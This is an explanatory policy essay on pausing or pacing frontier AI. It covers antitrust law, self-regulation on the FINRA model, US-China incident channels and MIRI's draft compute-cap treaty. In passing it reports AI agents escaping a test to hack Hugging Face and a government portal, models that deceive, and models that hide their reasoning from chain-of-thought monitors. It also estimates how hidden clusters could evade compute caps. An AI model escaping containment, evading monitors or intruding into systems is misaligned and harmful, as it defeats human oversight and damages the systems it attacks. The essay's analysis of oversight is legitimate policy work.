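Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A joint pause keeps members from overtaking one another, but developers outside the agreement can still catch up. If all the American companies stopped for six weeks and the Chinese ones did not, the American companies would lose between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead.

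How serious this is depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

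Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would be much weaker if everyone stopped, so Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply.

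### Would progress jump afterwards?

If developers stop training but keep buying chips, they can resume with much larger runs. The spread of AI since 2022 shows how quickly unused resources can turn into progress. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), chip factories and huge collections of digital text already existed when ChatGPT appeared, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

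That is roughly a fivefold increase each year. If growth continued at this rate during a pause, developers would have about 20% more compute after six weeks and five times as much after a year. The objection is therefore weak for short pauses but becomes strong as pauses get longer.

A protocol could reduce the jump after a pause by limiting the first training runs to slightly more than the last permitted size, then raising the limit in steps. A speed limit also has an advantage over a full stop, because developers learn from each somewhat better model before they build the next. But neither measure prevents researchers from saving up ideas during the slowdown and using them all at once afterwards.

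### Would developers waste the time?

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were still too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have dangerous behavior to study.

Anthropic has made some use of its delay. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is moving sensitive models to isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, though, since one serious flaw may matter more than thousands of small ones.

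In one week in July 2026, Anthropic spent 6% of its research and development compute on safety. If a company pauses its largest training run for six weeks but leaves the safety share of its compute unchanged, it gains time for safety work but few additional resources. If it triples that share during the pause, it does as much safety work, measured in compute, as it would otherwise have done in 18 weeks. A joint pause could therefore require each member to move a minimum amount of compute to safety, and embedded evaluators could check that the experiments were not capabilities research labeled as safety work.

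Slowing down also has drawbacks, even if developers use the time well. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan weigh a slowdown against the delay to cures and other benefits. Because the risks may turn out to be exaggerated, they want the United States to take steps now that would make a slowdown possible but have little downside if one is never needed.

### What would allow work to resume?

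OpenAI decided for itself when its September pause could end, and Anthropic will do the same in January. In a joint pause, developers would have to convince each other. A developer that is behind may want to pause for longer than the leader does, or may use the uncertainty to bargain.

Under Amodei's plan, developers would have to show that safety had improved along with their models' capabilities. Lifland doubts that anyone can judge this reliably yet. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But the AI Futures Project considers a cap on research compute a more promising way to slow progress now, since the parties can agree on a number without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

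Thezvi has a related worry about the risk reports that Amodei would make compulsory. It is hard to write reporting requirements that a reluctant company couldn't meet merely on paper, so an independent auditor would need the power to reject a report.

Pachocki wants the industry to name both the limit and what would allow developers to exceed it. His example of what would allow this is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes down before acting. OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitors, and Altman and Brockman would make the ability to monitor models the main condition for passing the first threshold.

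This is more concrete than "safe enough", and the parties could test it by giving a model harmful tasks in a closed environment and counting how many the monitor catches. They would still have to agree on the tasks and the pass mark, say 99 out of 100. The test could also become less reliable over time. Kaplan acknowledged that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when asked to. Developers therefore have good reason to agree on the test before they pause, while they can still read most of their models' reasoning.

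## May competitors lawfully coordinate, and should they be the ones to decide?

The protocol that let Ash and Cedar outvote Birch might be illegal under US antitrust law, which forbids rivals from acting together at their customers' expense. Three companies that agree to stop developing better products come close to breaking that law, even if their aim is to prevent a disaster.

### The American rule

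Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without asking how much harm they did. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

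An output restriction is an agreement to produce or sell less, as when oil producers cut supply and the price rises. If AI companies agree to delay their models, subscribers keep paying the same fee for an older product. Felstead therefore sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn a signed pausing agreement outright.

Competitors who coordinate for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers couldn't argue that competition itself was dangerous.

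Developers could reply that courts sometimes avoid condemning a type of arrangement outright when they have little experience of it, and an AI pause would be new. But the pause might still be unlawful under the rule of reason. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert argued that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. A court that took this view could count a more reliable product as a benefit to customers, but not the prevention of an escaped model's attack on a hospital that never bought the product.

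Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company doesn't break it by pausing alone, nor do several companies that pause at the same time, each for its own reasons. A protocol's provisions for notification, verification and exit make a joint pause credible, but they are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

A lawsuit is already testing what counts as an agreement between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying users (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other companies' leaders responded in public. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

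The public responses alone look like weak evidence. Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He endorses an opinion there but doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular delay. Private talks between the companies could matter more, depending on what they discussed.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, but private plaintiffs may worry companies most because they can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year, they would lose $120 million in total and the companies could owe $360 million.

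### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit the pace of AI development fits this wording even more closely than it fits the Sherman Act's.

Unlike the American law, Article 101 contains a written exemption. An agreement qualifies if it meets four conditions:

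1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

An agreement to slow progress fits awkwardly with the first condition, although developers could argue that safer technology is progress. The fourth condition becomes harder to meet as more developers join, yet a pause works best when they all join. Developers could answer that they still compete on price and on their existing products.

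A European precedent gives competitors who want to coordinate on AI safety some hope. In 1999, manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models, and the European Commission exempted their agreement from competition rules. The Commission counted the environmental benefit to society as well as buyers' lower electricity bills. An AI pause would differ, though, because it would hold back the most capable products rather than the worst.

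Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and if they are wrong they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The EU also has a standing exemption for joint research, but it is a poor fit for a pause because part of its rationale, which Felstead quotes, is that joint research can bring "a quicker launch" of new products.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation, from redistributing "windfall" profits to helping a rival to calm a race. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

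### Which joint acts are risky?

| Joint act | Legal risk | What changes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Low | Rises if the reports reveal prices, launch dates or training plans |
| Common tests | Fairly low | Rises if a failed test obliges every developer to stop |
| Common release standards | Moderate | Rises if the leaders choose a standard that keeps others out |
| Agreed pause | High | Disappears if a law requires the pause |
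| Penalties for members who break ranks | Very high | Falls if a public authority imposes the penalty |

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC accepted something close to the first of these acts when they said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as threat signatures. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reports about flaws in AI models, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

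A release standard is riskier than a test because it determines which products reach customers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can clear it.

Penalties increase the legal risk because rivals then act together against one company. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a guild of dress designers that boycotted shops for selling copies and fined its own members for breaking the boycott. An AI pact whose members cut off a defector's access to cloud computing would look similar to that boycott.

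Ash could therefore probably tell Birch and Cedar, without much legal risk, which test its model had failed. The two-of-three vote that makes Birch stop is riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, notes that companies have a much stronger position in court if they invest jointly in safety research and each choose their own development timeline. This is sensible legal advice, but a protocol that follows it has no decision rule and no required action.

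The shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose might reduce the antitrust risk. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give the developers a plausible argument that a court should apply the rule of reason. But a court could still treat the developers' separate contracts with the auditor as one agreement.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

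The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, which are mostly lawful already. Amodei's plan also includes limits on the rate of progress, and the companies would probably need legal protection for those. A waiver that covered only "conversations" would not be enough.

On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said it was considering whether to update its 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He was following the matter closely, but no company had contacted him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He said that anyone at a frontier lab who wanted to raise a concern "would get a meeting". Asked in April about cooperation between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against Chinese copying of their models, his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, called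 it "something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more hostile. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

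*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-November the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still debating whether an exemption was needed. Most opposed one but saw value in official guidance.

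The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and did not begin consulting on a replacement until February 2026. The Justice Department issued a memo on AI on 3 December, but according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, it explains how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls. The memo "creates no new legal obligations", and Smalley mentions no protection for rivals that coordinate.

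### Ways to make a pause lawful

Felstead discusses several remedies, which differ in whether they would protect an agreed pause.

| Remedy | What it does | Would it protect a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue over a specific plan | Partly, since private plaintiffs could still sue |
| New guidelines | The agencies describe the cooperation they consider safe | Partly, for the same reason |
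| Exemption for sharing information | Congress protects exchanges of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models | Probably not |
| Wider research law | Congress adds safety pauses to an existing law on joint research | Yes, though a court could still find a pause unreasonable |
| Defense Production Act | The President approves a voluntary agreement for national defence | Possibly |

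A business review letter is the quickest option, because the companies can request one from the US Justice Department today. The department can answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. If it won't say, the companies would be worse off than before, since they would have described their plans to the prosecutor and learned nothing. A favourable letter covers only the department's present intention, so it could still sue later.

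New guidelines would need different limits from the old ones, which generally presumed cooperation legally safe if the partners held no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. A pause that included every leading developer would probably fail both tests.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government owe damages only for the actual loss. In the example with 10 million subscribers, the companies would owe at most $120 million instead of $360 million. The law currently excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Felstead suggests an exception to this exclusion for pauses that respond to a specific danger and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

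This exception seems the best of the five for a pause. Courts could not condemn the pause outright, but they could still stop companies that abused the exception. But it needs an act of Congress, and it would work only if Congress also told the courts to count safety as a benefit. For shared tests and incident reports, a business review letter or new guidelines should be enough.

### The cartel charge

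An exemption would make a pause lawful but would not settle whether AI companies should decide on it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call with governments and other developers, so Gomez evidently doesn't object to every joint promise.

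The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let loss-making companies spend less on training without fear of a more aggressive rival. It also says that new regulations would burden start-ups and that cooperation with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models that undercut American ones. The article compares Amodei's plan to one from the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, wanted trade associations to keep prices high.

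Railway cartels lobbied for published rates because publication would reveal which members were secretly giving customers discounts. Amodei wants outsiders to verify that AI developers keep their safety commitments. Both arrangements expose members who cheat, so strict checks don't show whether an agreement protects the public or the companies.

The agreement's restrictions are better evidence of its purpose. A safety pact doesn't need to control prices or divide up customers, and it should loosen once the danger has passed. It should also place the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models, which are mostly the largest companies. The claim that limiting the pace of development would severely harm start-ups is weak against such a rule, but it is stronger for a company about to reach the frontier.

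The companies' financial motive for a pause doesn't show that the danger is invented, since a company can benefit from a pause that the public also needs. But because of this motive, the companies' word alone is not enough evidence that a pause is necessary or should continue.

### Should everyone wait for governments?

In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI added that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. Anthropic published its case for a coordinated pause the next day.

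The principle is sound because a pause affects patients, workers and entire countries, none of whom elected the companies' executives. But in September OpenAI itself proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves, and Altman told employees that the industry would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today.

The reply to OpenAI's June position is that waiting leaves a gap. If Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. Amodei estimates that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027, so even a government that wanted to act could be almost a year too late.

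The gap argument is weaker because Trump has considered a slowdown and rejected it, calling warnings about AI "hoaxes". If the companies then agree to slow the whole industry, they override an elected government's decision rather than act in the absence of one. They can answer that the government has not forbidden them to slow down, and that the danger extends to people in other countries who had no vote in American elections.

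The case for acting first therefore supports measures that are easy to reverse, such as incident reports, shared tests and perhaps a pause of a few weeks. It doesn't justify giving a group of companies lasting control over the pace of AI development. An agreement could expire after six months unless the companies persuaded a public authority to renew it.

### Which safeguards would answer the charge?

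Open membership answers only part of Gomez's complaint. In the 1980s American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The association that wrote the code was open to anyone, so the steel makers recruited new members to attend its annual meeting and vote against plastic. In 1988 the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of them stand. An AI body with open membership would need voting rules that prevent a rich member from doing the same.

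Public rules let a small developer see what it must do and let outsiders check that the leading developers didn't design the test around their own models. The body should publish its thresholds and its reasons for them, while keeping test questions and members' launch plans secret.

Outside directors help only if they are really independent. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative complains that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. This doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but a standards body would need strict rules on such connections.

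State supervision matters most, because a public authority can overrule the members. But it can fail too, because a supervisor that accepts the industry's reasoning can give a cartel official approval. The members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions until 1975, including four decades under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which allowed the practice.

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body that Hassabis took as his model, does well on all four counts:

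| Safeguard | How FINRA provides it |
|---|---|
| Open membership | Any registered broker that meets the standards can join |
| Public rules | The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment, and most need its approval |
| Outside directors | Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside |
| State supervision | The SEC can change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties |

These features depend on legislation. Congress created the system of supervised self-regulation for brokers in 1938, and courts have since held that antitrust law does not apply where it clearly conflicts with the SEC's supervision. The planned AI standards authority is to start without government oversight, so copying FINRA's board and rulebook would give it neither the supervision nor the legal protection that comes with it.

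FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one of them without serious harm to itself. Hassabis expects most of the AI body's funding to come from industry. If three founders paid equal shares, any of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving. A compulsory levy would reduce the pressure not to offend them, but it too would require a law.

The FINRA model fits tests and audits better than it fits a pause. FINRA polices how brokers treat their customers and doesn't tell the whole industry to sell less. An AI body with the power to pause the whole industry would need a supervisor that could approve each pause, set its length and end it early. The supervisor could also refuse to approve a pause, and probably would under a government that shared Trump's view of a slowdown.

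## What have governments agreed, and what would a treaty add?

A US supervisor could approve or refuse a pause only for American companies. Chinese developers answer to China's government, so a pause covering both countries needs an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up an incident channel. Neither had accepted a published limit on what its developers may train or release.

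### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved "very limited consensus", according to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. China objected to US export controls on AI chips. Its foreign ministry, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on AI, led the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its wider relationship with the US.

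Official talks then lapsed for two years. Xiao (2026) called this remarkable given the pace of AI development, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

AI was on the agenda when trade negotiators met in New York on September 20, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on creating an incident channel. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own list of results.

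The Chinese and US lists nearly match on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House fact sheet has the exchange happening "by November 2026" and that the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't mention the agreement on the term, and its English version still uses "AI". Neither government promised to test, limit or delay any model.

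Trump made the deal's limits clear that weekend when he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days after that speech, the US Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips through data centres abroad, which Chinese companies had used to train models. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

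In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The next day, at the White House, he said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not describe the guardrails or say when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

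Bessent gave one possible example when he said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. China's account mentions human control of AI in general but not military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The Czech article also asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an officer could sign once and let an AI system choose hundreds of targets that day.

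The idea isn't new either. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. For now, the joint guardrails are best understood as a plan to negotiate, which only the American side has described in any detail.

Relations cooled soon afterwards. On 30 November three US agencies warned American companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing called the warning "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to enter CIA and FBI networks, according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026). As of 5 December, the two governments had not announced whether the incident channel was working, according to Hà Nội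 Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. The article also reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged Western countries in a speech to set up an AI hotline with China.

Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which would be their next obvious chance to explain what the guardrails are. Trump told Fox News that Xi was coming, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). But on 4 December he said only that China would have a representative there, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), which lists the planned main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies.

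### What an incident channel has to settle

Suppose that in 2027 AI agents break into a Chinese power company's control systems, and the traffic comes from servers in Virginia. The US government could be attacking, criminals could be using an American model, or a model could have escaped from a company's test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal. It quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other in such a case that the attack was not deliberate.

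The Chinese duty officer picks up the line. Whether this helps depends on five things that the governments need to have settled beforehand.

The two governments need to define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would be "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" If the definition covers every intrusion in which someone used AI, the desks will get more reports than they can handle, because both countries suffer such intrusions all the time. If it lists only known dangers, it may miss a new kind of accident. The definition also has to let a government report an accident without admitting to an attack. No government will report its own spying, so a channel would do little about intrusions like those into the CIA and FBI networks.

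The desk needs staff at all hours who can answer calls, understand the technology and wake someone with authority to act. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs and China declined. If a treaty required an answer within, say, 15 minutes, a state could still refuse, but it would be breaching the treaty.

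The officer in Virginia's time zone then has to know the message is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice and writing, and AI agents that have entered a government network might block or forge messages. The safest arrangement is a line separate from ordinary networks, with codes the two sides have exchanged by hand.

The parties should also agree on what each may ask. They could ask whose model it is, whether the developer can stop it, and which network addresses the power company should block, because the answers would reveal little. The model's complete activity logs could expose commercial secrets and American cyber defences, so the US side would probably refuse a request for them, and the Chinese side might take the refusal as a sign of guilt. With an agreed list of questions, each side would know in advance which refusals to expect.

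Finally, the call has to lead to specific actions. The protocol could require the country where the agents are running to stop them or report within an hour that it can't, and require the other country not to retaliate in the meantime. A written explanation could follow within 30 days.

The two governments' September announcements don't cover any of this. Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also plan a memorandum on crisis communication. If a cyber incident were handled by both the channel's staff and the military, each government would have to make sure the two gave the same account.

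### Two Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. In 1972, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which deals with dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft.

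| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Any emergency | Listed dangerous acts, such as simulating an attack on a ship |
| Who answers | Staff at each end, who pass messages to the leaders | Ships' officers on the spot, and naval attachés afterwards |
| How a message is authenticated | Dedicated lines, with coding tapes delivered through embassies | Internationally recognised signals at sea, official contacts ashore |
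| What may be asked | Anything | What happened in a particular encounter |
| What must follow | Nothing | Exchange of information, and a review meeting every year |

The original hotline used teleprinters, so that leaders had the exact words and time to consider them. Operators tested it every hour.

The hotline was first put to serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake them for American intervention in the war. The Soviet side could see the aircraft but not their purpose, and an AI channel would be for situations much like this.

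The hotline worked less well when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. A channel can correct an honest misunderstanding, but it gives the receiver no way to tell whether the sender is lying.

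The naval agreement was instead meant to make incidents rarer. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The agreement set rules for how captains should behave at close quarters and required three to five days' notice of exercises that endangered ships or aircraft. American naval officials later reported far fewer serious incidents. Some of the improvement may have come from the thaw in relations in the early 1970s, but the agreement's annual meetings continued through the hostile early 1980s, when many other contacts stopped. Some dangerous behaviour continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

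An AI version might forbid companies from testing hacking agents on systems connected to the public internet, and require agents to carry an identifier that can be traced to their developer. This would prevent some incidents that governments could otherwise only explain afterwards over a hotline. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the victim of an AI intrusion may not know which country it came from, whereas two captains can usually see whose ship is whose and both crews witness a collision.

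China and the United States have held maritime safety talks since 1998. China cancelled a round of them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. If China treated the AI channel the same way, the channel could close when the risk of a misunderstanding was highest. The agreement should therefore require the desks to stay open during political disputes.

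### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The last step in Amodei's September plan is coordination with China. The Los Angeles Times lists four possible levels of coordination, from the most feasible to the hardest.

| Agreement | What the parties would have to verify | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | That models refuse to help, and that no government secretly exempts itself | Developers of open models, whose users can remove the safeguards |
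| Testing before release | That the test took place, and that the developer released the same model | Governments that reject foreign oversight, and companies that fear leaks |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | What AI agents do inside each developer's research department | The country behind or the country ahead, depending on the design |
| Full pacing or a pause | That nobody is training a large model anywhere, even in secret | Trump, investors, people waiting for cures, and Amodei himself at present |

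Two governments could fairly easily sign a ban on narrow uses of AI, because neither wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon. But such a ban could also be easy to break. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A ban on what companies' models may do for customers would be easier to check, since each government could put questions to the other's public models. That ban would probably have to exclude what armies do in secret.

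Testing before release goes further, because a government might have to accept a foreign or global body's judgement of its own companies' products. Trump's remark about "globalist regulation" suggests that the present US government would refuse. The exchange Bessent described is much milder, since it covers methods and leaves each country to test its own models. Even strict pre-release testing would miss models that developers use only internally.

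Which country loses from a speed limit depends on what is limited. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". This is true for the leader if the limit applies to everyone's rate of progress. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries slow to half speed. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 24 months to reach the current American level, so Beijing would have good reason to object. If the limit were instead a ceiling on how capable any model may be, China could catch up while American developers waited below it, and Washington would object. A compromise might let the country that is behind move faster until the gap had narrowed to an agreed size. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept this, since Trump intends to keep the lead.

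Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties relied on things satellites could count, such as missile silos. Outsiders have much less to count when research happens inside a company. The main technical question for the upper half of the ladder is how far other evidence can replace satellite photographs.

A full pause is the most demanding option, but its rule is in one way simpler than a speed limit's. Any large training run that inspectors find is a violation, whereas under a speed limit they must judge whether permitted research is going too fast. This may be why the most complete draft treaty starts from a halt.

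### A full draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until developers could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using existing AI.

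The draft limits training by the number of operations:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without declaration |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The cap is low. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the cap. Without the separate limit on further training, a developer could take a large model from before the treaty and keep improving it with reinforcement learning.

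A country could evade the caps by hiding chips, so the draft requires the owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Those 16 chips cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small companies as well as big ones. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

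A rough calculation shows why the threshold is so low. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run typically uses perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 16 would then need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone who stays just below the threshold can run small experiments unobserved but would need years to break the cap. A secret network of 60 such clusters could reach 10^24 in a month if its owner could make them work together efficiently.

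More efficient training methods would also weaken the cap. If efficiency rose fivefold each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had previously taken 2.5 × 10^25, more than the estimated total for training GPT-4. The draft would therefore require members to prohibit research that moves towards AI far beyond human abilities, including work on more efficient training algorithms. They would also prohibit research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training across many scattered small clusters.

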